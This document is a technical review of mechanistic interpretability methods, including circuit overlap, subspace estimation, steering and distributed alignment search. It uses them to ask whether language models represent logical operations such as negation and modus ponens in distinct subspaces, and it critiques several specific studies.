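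But the evidence that middle layers represent rules comes from word patterns, while the evidence that they matter comes from mathematics problems, so the model may not use its representation of ABBA to solve those problems. Skipping a layer also removes everything else it does, such as tracking numbers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the interventions don't identify the algorithm.

Patching could connect the two findings. The prompts for ABBA and ABBB each contain two complete examples followed by three words of a third. Those three words could be the same in both prompts, such as "cat dog dog". The correct next word would then be "cat" under ABBA and "dog" under ABBB. A researcher could copy a middle layer's contribution from one prompt to the other and see whether the model's next word changes to fit the rule of the prompt it was copied from.

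Even then, a shared depth would be weak evidence of shared computation. Jeong and colleagues could read eight different operations best from the middle layers, and the suppression head for syllogisms is in layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium's 24. But each of GPT-2 Medium's layers contains 16 heads and a feed-forward layer, which can do different things at the same time. The location of the "middle" also varies. The region Zhang and colleagues identify in Qwen3-4B begins in the early layers.

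### Shared components and shared computation

Comparing components is more precise than comparing layers, but circuits with similar overlap can differ greatly in how well they transfer between tasks. Hanna and colleagues ran circuits for one task on the inputs of another, a test called cross-task faithfulness. One task was to name a capital's country, and another was to name an item's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which may be why it transferred better.

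*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* applies both measures to ten tasks in five models. Circuits for arithmetic with digits and with number words were similar, although their inputs look different. Circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and for spelling it out differed more, even though both tasks use the same expression. So the wording of the input can't fully explain which circuits are similar.

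The study also compared finding the first operation in an arithmetic expression with finding the lowest phrase in a sentence. Both tasks require working out a nested structure, but neither circuit performed well on the other's task. Arithmetic and linguistic circuits remained largely separate at three circuit sizes, though size affected some details. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fixed-size circuit for spelling out expressions also performed reasonably well on arithmetic. The researchers suspect it contained unnecessary edges, because this kind of transfer was weaker for Qwen3-8B's circuits when they kept only enough edges to reach a faithfulness of 0.85.

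Low transfer of circuits between two kinds of task is weaker evidence that their mechanisms are separate when circuits also transfer badly between tasks of the same kind. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares tasks about linguistic form, such as grammar, with tasks that use language for something else. Median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 and 0.14 within the two groups, and 0.01 and 0.05 between them. Circuits transferred better within a group than between groups, but a circuit for one task still usually failed on other tasks in its own group.

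A circuit for one task can fail on another even if the two tasks share a step. Suppose modus ponens requires steps X and Y, and negation requires X and Z. The circuit for modus ponens lacks Z, so it fails on negation. Removing X and testing both tasks would reveal that both depend on it.

High overlap can also make two circuits look more alike than they are, because counting shared heads doesn't detect differences in what those heads do. A head that copies information to the last token might belong to both circuits and copy something different in each. It might also write the two kinds of information along perpendicular directions, in which case a researcher could change one without disturbing the other.

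## Estimating a subspace for each operation and measuring overlap

To find out whether two operations use different directions, researchers estimate a subspace for each one and measure how much the subspaces overlap.

### From sentence pairs to a subspace

Most methods start from the activation differences within minimal pairs, taken at one layer:

difference = h(edited sentence) − h(original sentence)

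Averaging the differences over many pairs gives the mean-difference direction. Effects that vary from pair to pair, such as those of particular nouns, tend to cancel.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) can find several directions at once. The researcher stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix D, with one column for each dimension of the activation, and factorises it:

D = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors. The differences have the largest total squared projection along the first column, the next largest along the second, and so on. The first k columns span a k-dimensional subspace.

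Researchers often centre the differences first, by subtracting their mean from every row. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) does this so that the directions reflect how the differences vary and not a constant offset. But that offset may be what a researcher is looking for. Suppose three pairs give the differences (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 0). The edit always moves the activation by 10 along the first coordinate. After centring, the rows are (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so SVD returns the second coordinate, and the rank-1 subspace contains none of the shared shift. If the differences were (5, 1), (15, −1) and (10, 0), SVD would return a direction close to the mean, because the size of the shift now varies a lot.

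### Cosines and principal angles

The cosine measures the overlap between two single directions. For example, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. A push of 10 along u adds (10, 0) to the activation. This also moves the activation 8 along v, because the dot product of (10, 0) and v is 8, so it changes the input to any later layer that reads v. To avoid this, a researcher can push along (0.6, −0.8), which is at right angles to v. A push of 10 then moves the activation 6 along u and 0 along v.

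By the same arithmetic, moving an activation by 10 along the validity direction estimated by Bertolazzi and colleagues also moves it by 4.8 to 6.4 along their plausibility direction. Steering one judgement also affected the other in fewer layers of Qwen3-14B than of Qwen2.5-32B, the more biased model.

Subspaces of higher rank need several angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces, the cosines of these angles are the singular values of UᵀV, a result that *JIVEAdapter* (2026) credits to Björck and Golub. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) averages the squared cosines into one score:

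overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

The overlap score is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical or the smaller lies inside the larger. Different arrangements can produce the same intermediate score. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have cosines of 1 and 0, while two planes that are 45° apart in every direction have cosines of 0.71 and 0.71. Both pairs have an overlap of 0.5, but only in the first can a researcher change an activation within one plane without changing its projection onto the other, by moving it along the unshared line.

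Two random subspaces of rank k in d dimensions have an expected overlap of k/d, as *Keep It CALM* (2026) notes, which is 0.0016 for rank 4 in 2,560 dimensions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses random subspaces as its baseline, and finds that the subspaces in which Llama represents the results of different tasks overlap far more than 1,000 random pairs do. However, this baseline is easy to exceed because activations vary much more along some directions than others, so subspaces estimated from any two sets of activations are likely to share some of those directions.

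A stricter baseline uses the directions along which activations vary most, chosen without any labels. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied it to subspaces for language. They translated mathematics problems into several languages, took the difference between two versions of each problem, and measured how much of it a subspace captured:

capture = (squared length of the part inside the subspace) / (squared length of the whole difference)

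Punglia and colleagues looked at the layer where capture was lowest in each of four models. Rank-10 subspaces built from the average activation for each language captured 24.0% to 44.8% of the difference. In two of the models, the label-free directions captured slightly more than these subspaces did (26.5% against 24.0%, and 34.6% against 32.8%). A comparison with random directions alone would have made the language subspaces look far more distinctive, since even a random subspace of rank 100 captured only 2.8% in one test. After they removed the language subspace, a new probe could still identify the language more than 99.7% of the time, so the subspace didn't contain all the information about language.

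### Six operations in four models

Aljaafari and colleagues estimated subspaces for six operations in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?* They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 300 examples of each, for a total of 1,800. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis that follows from it, such as "The company hired three new engineers last month" and "The company hired new engineers". An edit to the hypothesis is then meant to change the label:

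| Operation | Edited hypothesis | Intended label | Average selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The company did not hire new engineers. | contradiction | 1.03 |
| Antonymy | The company fired new engineers. | contradiction | – |
| Quantification | The company hired no new engineers. | contradiction | 1.96 |
| Abstraction | The company hired new staff. | neutral | 2.13 |
| Specification | The company hired new software engineers. | neutral | 1.21 |
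| Co-hyponymy | The company hired new designers. | neutral | 1.88 |

The abstraction example has the wrong label. Engineers are staff, so a company that hired three new engineers hired new staff, and the hypothesis still follows. Replacing a term with a more general one normally preserves entailment in an affirmative sentence like this one. If many of the abstraction pairs have this flaw, a model that keeps answering "entailment" on them is right, and a push that changes its answer to "neutral" causes an error.

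The study covers Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3-mini and Gemma-3-4B (Gemma-4B in the paper). At the last token, the researchers took activation differences from the residual stream and from the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, which makes 12 combinations of model and component. For each operation and layer, they centred the differences and kept the first four SVD directions. They then calculated a selectivity ratio:

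selectivity = (average squared projection of the operation's own differences) / (average squared projection of the other operations' differences)

Both averages use projections onto the same subspace. A ratio of 1 means the subspace captures the operation's own differences only as strongly as those of the other operations.

At the best layer for each combination, selectivity ranged from 1.16 in Phi-3's residual stream to 2.07 in Gemma-4B's feed-forward outputs. All 12 ratios were significantly higher than those for random subspaces. The best layers were 59% to 97% of the way through the models. The table's averages for single operations cover all 12 combinations. The paper gives no average for antonymy but reports that selectivity for antonymy and negation fell below 1 in several combinations.

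The six-way classifier used the differences after projection onto these subspaces, and its accuracy ranged from 84.8% to 99%. The lowest accuracy came from Gemma-4B's feed-forward outputs, which had the highest selectivity, so the two measures don't track the same property. The classifier also did well in early layers. In Qwen2.5-3B's feed-forward outputs, its best layer was the second of 36, with 95.9% accuracy. In Gemma-4B's residual stream, accuracy peaked at layer 7 of 34 and selectivity at layer 31. When the models' output matrices were applied to each layer, the scores for the correct label stood out most clearly 86% to 94% of the way through. The operations are therefore easy to tell apart long before the models reach an answer. The models may represent the operations first, or the classifier may be detecting words such as "not" and "no".

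### What the selectivity ratio measures

Centring may explain negation's low ratio. If adding "not" shifts activations in much the same way every time, most of the shift is in the mean, which centring removes before SVD. The remaining variation may reflect which verb the sentence negates. Antonymy and abstraction involve a different pair of words in each example, so their subspaces may partly reflect the meanings of those words. A high ratio could then arise because one set of examples replaces verbs and another replaces nouns.

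The ratio also depends on the length of the activation differences. Suppose negation and antonymy shift activations along the same mix of directions, but negation's shifts are 1.4 times as long. Because the projections are squared, negation gets a ratio of about 2 and antonymy about 0.5, although their subspaces are identical. Aljaafari and colleagues chose a ratio to make their measure independent of scale. That works if all activations in a layer become larger, but not if one operation produces longer differences than another. The ratios for whole models largely avoid the problem, because they divide one average over the operations by another (in this example, 1.5 by 1.5). The problem is more likely to affect the ranking of operations. Abstraction, for instance, has the highest ratio and also raises the median length of the hypothesis from 9 to 11 tokens, which could make its activation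 differences longer. The capture fraction of Punglia and colleagues would remove the effect of the differences' length, because it divides each squared projection by the squared length of the difference.

SVD also has an advantage over random subspaces because it chooses the four directions that best fit an operation's own examples, including any accidental patterns in them. If the ratio is computed on the same examples, it will tend to exceed 1 even for arbitrary groups of sentences. A fairer test would shuffle the operation labels, estimate new subspaces and recalculate the ratio. This test matters most for the smallest ratios, such as 1.16.

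### Steering and interference between operations

The researchers then added each operation's direction to the residual stream while the model processed unedited pairs. They counted how often the answer changed from "entailment" to the label the operation should produce. The table gives these rates for the mean-difference direction at the best layer and strength.

| Operation | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B |
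|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 96% | 6% | 56% |
| Antonymy | 78% | 100% | 20% |
| Quantification | 26% | 22% | 42% |
| Abstraction | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Specification | 46% | 96% | 4% |
| Co-hyponymy | 16% | 98% | 14% |

Selectivity predicts these results poorly. Negation has a much lower average ratio than abstraction but steers better in two of the three models. The operations that work are also completely different from one model to the next.

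Gemma-4B had the highest selectivity, but it is missing from the table because steering had almost no effect on it. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that well-separated directions aren't necessarily easy to steer. That may be true, but Gemma-4B isn't a good example because its ratio of 2.07 comes from the feed-forward outputs, while steering acts on the residual stream. Its ratio in the residual stream was 1.35, about the same as the 1.34 of Qwen3-1.7B, which did respond to steering.

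The pushes of 5, 10 and 20 used on all models may also have been too small for Gemma-4B. At the layer where the residual stream was most selective, the average squared projection was about 1,880 in Gemma-4B, compared with 7 in Qwen2.5-3B. The square roots are 43 and 2.7, so the largest push was less than half of a typical shift in Gemma-4B and more than seven times a typical shift in Qwen2.5-3B. (The appendix describes these figures as magnitudes. If they are not squared, the mismatch is even greater.) In the other models, pushes of 0.5 to 2 had substantially smaller effects. Scaling the push to each model's typical shift would show whether Gemma-4B really resists steering.

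The study also compared the mean-difference direction with the first SVD direction. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.46 for quantification to 0.81 for specification. In results pooled over three models and over pushes that added or removed an operation, the mean-difference direction changed the answer 6.6 percentage points more often than the SVD direction, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.157). For Qwen3-1.7B, the mean-difference direction was usually better at adding an operation, but the SVD direction was better at removing all six. An SVD direction has no natural sign, since v and −v fit the data equally well, so some SVD pushes may have gone in the wrong direction unless the researchers fixed the sign.

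To measure interference, they took the SVD direction for one operation and applied it to examples from another. The score is the rate of changed answers minus the rate for random pushes, averaged over all layers and all four models. Specification interfered most:

| Direction from | Applied to | Interference |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Antonymy | 0.112 |
| Specification | Quantification | 0.095 |
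| Co-hyponymy | Antonymy | 0.083 |
| Quantification | Abstraction | 0.081 |
| Specification | Abstraction | 0.076 |

The other 25 combinations scored at most 0.07, so the paper calls interference sparse. But these scores are averages that include Gemma-4B, which showed almost no interference. In Qwen2.5-3B, 20 of the 30 combinations exceeded 0.07, compared with 12 in Phi-3 and 6 in Qwen3-1.7B.

Negation interfered least as a source, averaging 0.018, despite its low selectivity. The researchers take this as evidence that selectivity and independence are different properties. However, negation's SVD direction also changed few answers on negation's own examples in two models (0% in Qwen2.5-3B and 6% in Qwen3-1.7B), and a direction that has little effect on any examples can't interfere much. Specification's SVD direction, by contrast, changed the answers on 96% of specification's own examples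 in Qwen2.5-3B. Dividing each interference score by the direction's effect on its own examples would separate specificity from strength.

It is also unclear what the test interferes with. In the main steering test, the pushes act on unedited pairs. If the interference test also uses unedited pairs, the examples from the antonymy set don't contain an antonym yet, and the specification direction only changes the answer for a new set of entailed sentences. We would expect that from any direction that generalises. A better test would push along the specification direction while the model processes "The company fired new engineers", and check whether the model still classifies the pair as a contradiction.

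### Controlling for the label

Each operation always comes with the same label, so its subspace could be a subspace for the label instead. In addition to the classifiers trained within one label, the appendix has three controls relevant to this possibility.

When the researchers compared only operations with the same label, selectivity averaged 1.154, with a minimum of 1.003. So their subspaces are barely distinguishable by this measure.

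They also estimated a label subspace, which had an average overlap of 0.868 with the operation subspaces and accounted for 87.8% of the variance in the differences. Removing it from the differences raised selectivity from 1.185 to 2.841. Subtracting the same amount from both parts of a ratio that is already above 1 always raises the ratio, so this increase is not by itself strong evidence for operation-specific structure. Suppose the average squared projections are 11.85 for an operation's own differences and 10 for the others, and both include 9 from shared directions. Removing the shared part leaves 2.85 and 1, so the ratio rises from 1.185 to 2.85, while the gap between the two stays at 1.85. The result is therefore consistent with a small operation-specific component that was already present before the removal.

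Removing the label subspace probably also removes more than the label. The difference between the average activations for contradiction and neutral pairs is a single direction, and the label alone seems unlikely to account for 88% of the variance. The subspace may include the directions along which activations vary most for any edit.

Interference was no stronger between operations with the same label than between operations with different labels. It averaged 0.036 for same-label pairs and 0.054 for different-label pairs in Qwen3-1.7B, and 0.100 for both in Qwen2.5-3B. This rules out the simplest explanation, that each direction just promotes its own label. The directions could still cause a general push away from "entailment", which would affect both groups equally.

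Overall, the study gives good evidence that activations differ between operations and weaker evidence that each operation has a subspace of its own.

### The same proof in prose and symbols

If a subspace encodes modus ponens itself, it should work equally well whether the argument is written in English, logical notation or code. Testing the same argument in all three forms reduces the influence of particular words, such as "if" and "not".

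In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) looked for directions shared by prose and symbolic proofs. One of their datasets, PrOntoQA, contains problems about invented categories. An example is "Mip is a flurp. All flurps are red. So Mip is red", with the symbolic counterpart flurp(Mip), ∀x (flurp(x) → red(x)), red(Mip).

The researchers averaged each proof's activations over its tokens. They then used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds one direction for prose and another for symbols such that the projections of matching proofs correlate as strongly as possible. For example, if three prose proofs have projections of 1, 2 and 3, and their symbolic versions have 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect. CCA then finds further pairs of directions whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With more dimensions than examples, CCA can find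 perfect correlations in noise, so the researchers first used PCA to compress the activations while keeping 98% of their variance. They kept 32 directions on the prose side.

While the model wrote out its reasoning, they amplified the part of each activation that lay in this subspace:

new h = h + λ × (length of h) × (projection of h, scaled to length 1)

They chose the layer and λ on separate development examples. Steering raised accuracy in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 11 percentage points. These gains are useful, but putting three worked examples in the prompt did better than steering in 11 of the 20 combinations.

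Several controls support the subspace. With Llama-3.1-8B on PrOntoQA, steering along random directions did not consistently improve accuracy, and reversing the steering sharply reduced it. Accuracy was 70.6% without steering, 73.0% with 16 directions, 75.4% with 32 and 71.0% with 64. Steering hardly changed accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge (65.2% to 65.0%). A subspace estimated only from PrOntoQA also improved accuracy on LogiQA 2.0, which comes from civil service exams, by 2.6 to 4.4 points.

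The subspace clearly contains something helpful, but it's doubtful that this is logic. Both versions of a proof share the names, the invented categories and a final English sentence that states the answer. These vary a great deal from problem to problem, and CCA can only use what varies. The logical form varies much less, since the main PrOntoQA problems are all chains of five similar steps, and a rule that every proof applies in the same way adds nothing to the correlation.

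Two of the paper's results fit this explanation. Tokens for individuals and categories had the largest share of their activations inside the subspace, ahead of quantifiers and negation. The correlation between the two versions was also high in the early layers, where we'd expect shared words to matter most, then fell in the middle layers and rose again. To isolate the logic, Fang and colleagues could rename everything in the symbolic version and use problems with many different logical forms. The two versions would then share mainly their logical form and answer.

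Some of the gains may also come from the model stopping sooner. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model hadn't finished within 1,024 tokens, and their example of a failure is a model that keeps checking irrelevant facts. On PrOntoQA problems that Llama-3.1-8B originally got wrong, steering shortened the reasoning by almost ten steps on average. Comparing only the problems where the model finished both with and without steering would show how much of the improvement remains.

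### Eighteen concepts in six formats

Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, used a wider range of formats. They wrote three examples of each of 18 concepts, including modus ponens, greatest common divisors and mental rotation, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. They gave the resulting 324 texts to five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

They analysed the activations with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which works on distances between inputs:

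1. Measure how different the activations are for every pair of texts. There are 52,326 pairs.
2. Make a second list with 0 for each pair that shares a concept and 1 for every other pair.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists.
4. Shuffle the labels of the texts many times and repeat, to see what correlation would arise by chance.

The shuffling is necessary because each text appears in 323 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. At the best layers, the correlation with concept was 0.10 to 0.20, which is significant but small. The correlation with format was 0.43 to 0.53.

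To isolate the concepts, Yuan and Su averaged the activations for each concept over all formats and examples, then used PCA on the 18 averages and kept ten directions. Inside this subspace, the correlation with concept rose to 0.32–0.37 and the correlation with format fell to 0.12 or less. Some of this change is guaranteed, since they chose the directions to separate those concepts. But when they left out nine concepts and estimated the subspace from the other nine, the correlation for the omitted concepts was still about 0.3, so the subspace captures something that the formats share.

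The subspace may well represent the topic, since an example about sets differs from one about rotation in any format, whatever rule it uses. Some texts also name the rule. The Python example for modus ponens defines a function called "modus_ponens", and the structured version includes "Rule: MP". A much better test of whether the subspace represents inference rules would be to distinguish modus ponens from the contrapositive using the same sentences about rain, with the rule names removed.

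The researchers also patched the subspace. They replaced the ten coordinates at the last token with those from the same concept in another format, and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

| What they replaced | Top tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| The ten concept directions | 90–96% |
| The ten directions of highest variance | 60–74% |
| The whole activation | 44–56% |
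| Ten random directions | about 99% |

They interpret the first row as evidence that the concept directions are compatible across formats and sufficient for reasoning. But the score is high whenever a patch changes little, which is why random directions score highest. Removing the concept directions did change the output, but removing five directions that encode format changed it more, by a factor of 1.6 in GPT-2 XL and between 14 and 21 in the other four models. Patching in a different concept would be more informative. If the subspace encodes the inference rule, replacing modus ponens with another rule should change the conclusion in a predictable way. The texts would need rewriting first, because they already include their conclusions, so the model has nothing to infer.

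The patching figures also have a problem. In all five models, the percentage preserved by the concept patch lies above its own 95% confidence interval. For GPT-2 XL, the percentage is 90.4% and the interval is 82% to 89%. The percentages and the intervals may cover different layers or pairs of formats.

When the researchers replaced the whole activation, patches from English into mathematics preserved 65% to 73% of the top tokens, but patches from English into Python preserved only 16% to 22%. Yuan and Su attribute this gap to a difference between stating a relation and carrying out a procedure. A simpler possibility is that very different tokens tend to follow a line of code.

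### Finding subspaces without naming the operations

All these methods start with the researcher's list of operations or concepts, and they return a subspace for each item even if the model doesn't divide its work that way. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) divides activation space without such a list.

The method relies on the fact that a variable has only one value at a time. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". Suppose an activation encodes two independent variables with ten values each, in separate subspaces. If 1,000 activations are projected onto either subspace, they form ten distinct points, with about 100 activations at each. If they are projected onto a subspace that mixes the two variables, they can form up to 100 distinct points, with about ten activations at each. Activations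 therefore have closer neighbours when the subspaces separate the variables correctly.

The method, called neighbour distance minimisation, works in four steps:

1. Rotate the activation space and divide its coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
2. For each activation, find its nearest neighbour within each block.
3. Adjust the rotation to make these distances as small as possible.
4. Merge blocks that still carry a lot of information about each other, and continue until no such pairs remain.

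In a small artificial network with two known groups of features, the method recovered both groups almost perfectly. The researchers then tested it on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had identified the circuits for two tasks. They replaced one block at a time with its value from a different input and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. The coefficient is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 if one block has nearly all of the effect. The method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation. The 0.71 is probably a little too high, because it comes from the settings that did best on these tests.

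The method also found separate subspaces in Qwen2.5-1.5B for knowledge from training and knowledge from the prompt. Each prompt made a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked which prize he won. The model repeated the false statement about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced one 256-dimensional block with its value from a prompt about an invented person, about whom the model had learned nothing in training, the model always repeated the false statement. They also tried replacing the block with its value from a prompt in which only the first mention of the name was invented, which should disrupt copying from the prompt. This did not have the same effect. A different block, with 64 dimensions, mattered mainly for copying.

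The subspaces that Huang and Hahn could interpret encode things like the current token, its position and the topic. Huang and Hahn haven't shown that any subspace carries an inference rule. Their method may not be well suited to finding one, because it starts with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, while an operation might need only a few, and it requires the subspaces to be orthogonal. It could still provide an independent check on the six-operation study. A researcher could divide the activation space without using the operation labels, then see whether the differences for negation fall mostly into one subspace and those for antonymy into another.

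## Finding a variable's subspace by swapping its value between inputs

The methods in the previous section pick a subspace from the geometry of the activations, then check whether it affects the answer. In distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced, the researcher instead starts by working out how the answer should change when one variable takes a different value, then searches for a subspace that produces this change.

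### An algorithm with an agent and a patient

DAS comes from a framework called causal abstraction, in which a researcher writes a simple algorithm that might explain the model's answers and matches each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the model. According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm is an abstraction of the model if changing a variable and changing the matching part of the model lead to the same output.

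For "The doctor treated the lawyer", the algorithm could be:

1. Store "doctor" in the variable AGENT.
2. Store "lawyer" in the variable PATIENT.
3. If the question is about the one who acts, output AGENT. Otherwise, output PATIENT.

To test AGENT, the researcher takes a value from a second sentence, such as "The nurse called the pilot". This sentence is the source, and the sentence about the doctor is the base. In the algorithm, the researcher sets AGENT to "nurse" and leaves PATIENT as "lawyer". The researcher then runs the model on both sentences and copies the contents of the proposed agent subspace from the source's activation into the base's, at one layer and at a single token that comes after both nouns. This is an interchange intervention. The table gives the answers the algorithm predicts.

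| Copied from the source | Question about the agent | Question about the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | doctor | lawyer |
| Agent subspace | nurse | lawyer |
| Patient subspace | doctor | pilot |
| Whole activation | nurse | pilot |

Swapping the value in a good agent subspace changes the model's answers about the agent but not those about the patient. Ordinary patching, which copies the whole activation, also changes the answers about the agent, so questions about the patient are needed to test whether the subspace is specific to the agent.

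The source sentences should include passives, so that the agent is not always the first noun. If the source is "The pilot was called by the nurse", copying the agent should give "nurse", while copying the first noun would give "pilot".

### Learning what to swap

DAS learns a rotation of the activation space and swaps k of the rotated coordinates. Let R be the matrix whose k rows are the directions to swap, all perpendicular and of length 1. In the notation of *HyperDAS* (2025), slightly simplified, the edited activation is:

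new h = base h + Rᵀ(R × source h − R × base h)

Suppose the subspace is a single direction, u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the base activation is (2, 1, 3), and the source activation is (1, 8, 4). Their coordinates along u are 2 and 7, so the swap adds 5u to the base and gives (5, 5, 3). This sets the base's coordinate along u to the source's value of 7 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

The model then finishes its run from the edited activation. Training adjusts R to reduce the cross-entropy between the model's output and the algorithm's answer, while the model's weights stay fixed. The training examples have to include questions about the patient, because otherwise the loss would not penalize R for capturing the patient as well.

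In steering, the researcher chooses the size of the push. A swap instead sets each coordinate to a value the model produced for a real input, though the resulting combination of coordinates may be one that no input produces.

DAS can also fail when the model encodes each variable along its own direction, because it requires the directions it swaps to be perpendicular to the ones it keeps. Suppose an activation equals agent × (1, 0) + patient × (0.6, 0.8). The agent and patient values are 1 and 1 in the base input, and 2 and 3 in the source input. Swapping along (1, 0) leaves the patient at 1 but sets the agent to 3.2 instead of 2, because the source's patient value also contributes along that direction. Swapping along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the patient's direction, sets the agent to 2 but lowers the patient to 0.4. A low score therefore doesn't rule out two separate variables,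 since their directions may not be perpendicular.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Suppose a researcher swaps the agent subspace 200 times, with 100 questions about the agent and 100 about the patient. If the output matches in 150 cases, the accuracy is 150/200 = 0.75.

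This sounds better than it is. An agent swap shouldn't change the answers about the patient, so a model that answers correctly already matches the prediction on those 100 questions without any swap. The swaps have raised the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75, out of a possible rise from 0.5 to 1:

share of possible gain = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

The 150 matches could also be 90 on agent questions and 60 on patient questions, or 50 and 100. *HyperDAS* names the two parts separately. The cause score is the share of swaps that successfully change the targeted attribute, here 0.9 or 0.5. The isolation score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, here 0.6 or 1. *SAEBench* (2025) averages the two into one disentanglement score. Copying nothing (cause 0, isolation 1) and copying everything (cause 1, isolation 0) therefore both score 0.5.

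A subspace with intermediate accuracy can also work almost perfectly within certain groups of inputs but often fail between them. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half of the time. DAS found an early location for the final answer with an accuracy of about 0.78. The researchers grouped the inputs so that swaps within a group almost always worked. "A and B" was always false in one group, so the answer was C, and always true in the other. Swaps between the groups often failed, so this location didn't hold the final answer in general. Similarly, an agent subspace with an accuracy of 0.75 might work for every active sentence but only half of the passive ones.

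### Changing one attribute of a city and keeping the rest

*RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for this kind of separation. It covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each, such as country, language and continent. If a researcher copies only the country from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that copying whole activations should fail this test because it also copies the other attributes.

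*MIB* (2025), the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes the country, continent and language tests from RAVEL. Half of its questions ask about the attribute that the researchers swap. It adds tests from other tasks, two of which concern steps in a calculation:

- **Position of the answer.** In a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, the algorithm first finds the position of the right option, then reads off its letter. The source can differ in both position and letters. Copying the position should give the letter at that position in the base question, while copying the letter should give the source's letter.
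- **Carrying in addition.** In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so a 1 carries over and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, nothing carries. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change 42 to 32.

In *MIB*, DAS did best on most of these variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results from a competition in which one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. One version passes the coordinates through tanh, which maps numbers to between −1 and 1. The other adds a small neural network during training. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B in percent at the best layer, with the average over layers in brackets.

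| Variable | Whole activation | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 62 (53) | 83 (75) | 89 (84) | 89 (83) |
| Country | 53 (47) | 64 (58) | 79 (70) | 78 (70) |
| Language | 57 (47) | 70 (63) | 79 (72) | 79 (72) |
| Position of the answer | 68 (46) | 91 (77) | – | 94 (81) |
| Carry | 45 (35) | 65 (54) | 65 (53) | – |

For the three city attributes, not intervening on the model would score about 50%, because half of the questions require no change. For country, DAS scores 64%, which is 28% of the possible gain over that baseline, and the newer method scores 79%, which is 58% of it. So even the best method only partially separates a city's country from its other attributes.

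The gain on answer position is less certain. Each test set has 50 questions, so a three-point difference comes from one or two questions per set. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible non-linear method may learn to compute the variable on its own instead of finding it in the model, and they ask for more controls.

The carry remains difficult to locate. *MIB* reports "faint signs of success" for Llama, but results no better than chance for Gemma-2-2B, where DAS reached 35% at its best layer. The results probably differ because Llama's tokenizer encodes a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma's encodes each digit separately. The models may not use a carry at all, or may represent it in a way that a linear subspace can't capture.

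DAS also needs an algorithm that can calculate the right answer for every pair of inputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) requires only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. In its example, a question about the colour of coconuts has options labelled X, C, P and A, and the right one is second. If the right option in the source question is fourth, copying its position should make the model answer A. The training target is the model's own probability distribution over the source question's four options, so the researcher doesn't need to know the right answers.

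With the same amount of data and training, this method does about as well on the benchmark as supervised methods like DAS. Muratore and Mathis also trained a subspace that can be set directly, without a source question. Setting it produced the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases.

### How many coordinates to swap

If k is too small, the swap transfers only part of the variable. If k is too large, the swap also transfers other variables, and if k equals the activation's number of dimensions, it copies the whole activation.

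A version called boundless DAS learns k along with the rotation. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, give a formula with a boundary at each end of the subspace. For a subspace that begins at the first rotated coordinate, it reduces to:

weight of coordinate i = sigmoid((c − i) / β)

new coordinate i = weight × source value + (1 − weight) × base value

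Training adjusts the boundary c while gradually lowering β. With c = 10.5 and β = 2, coordinate 8 has a weight of 0.78 and coordinate 13 a weight of 0.22, so the swap blends the two inputs. Once β reaches 0.1, the weights are almost exactly 1 and 0, and the swap copies the first ten coordinates.

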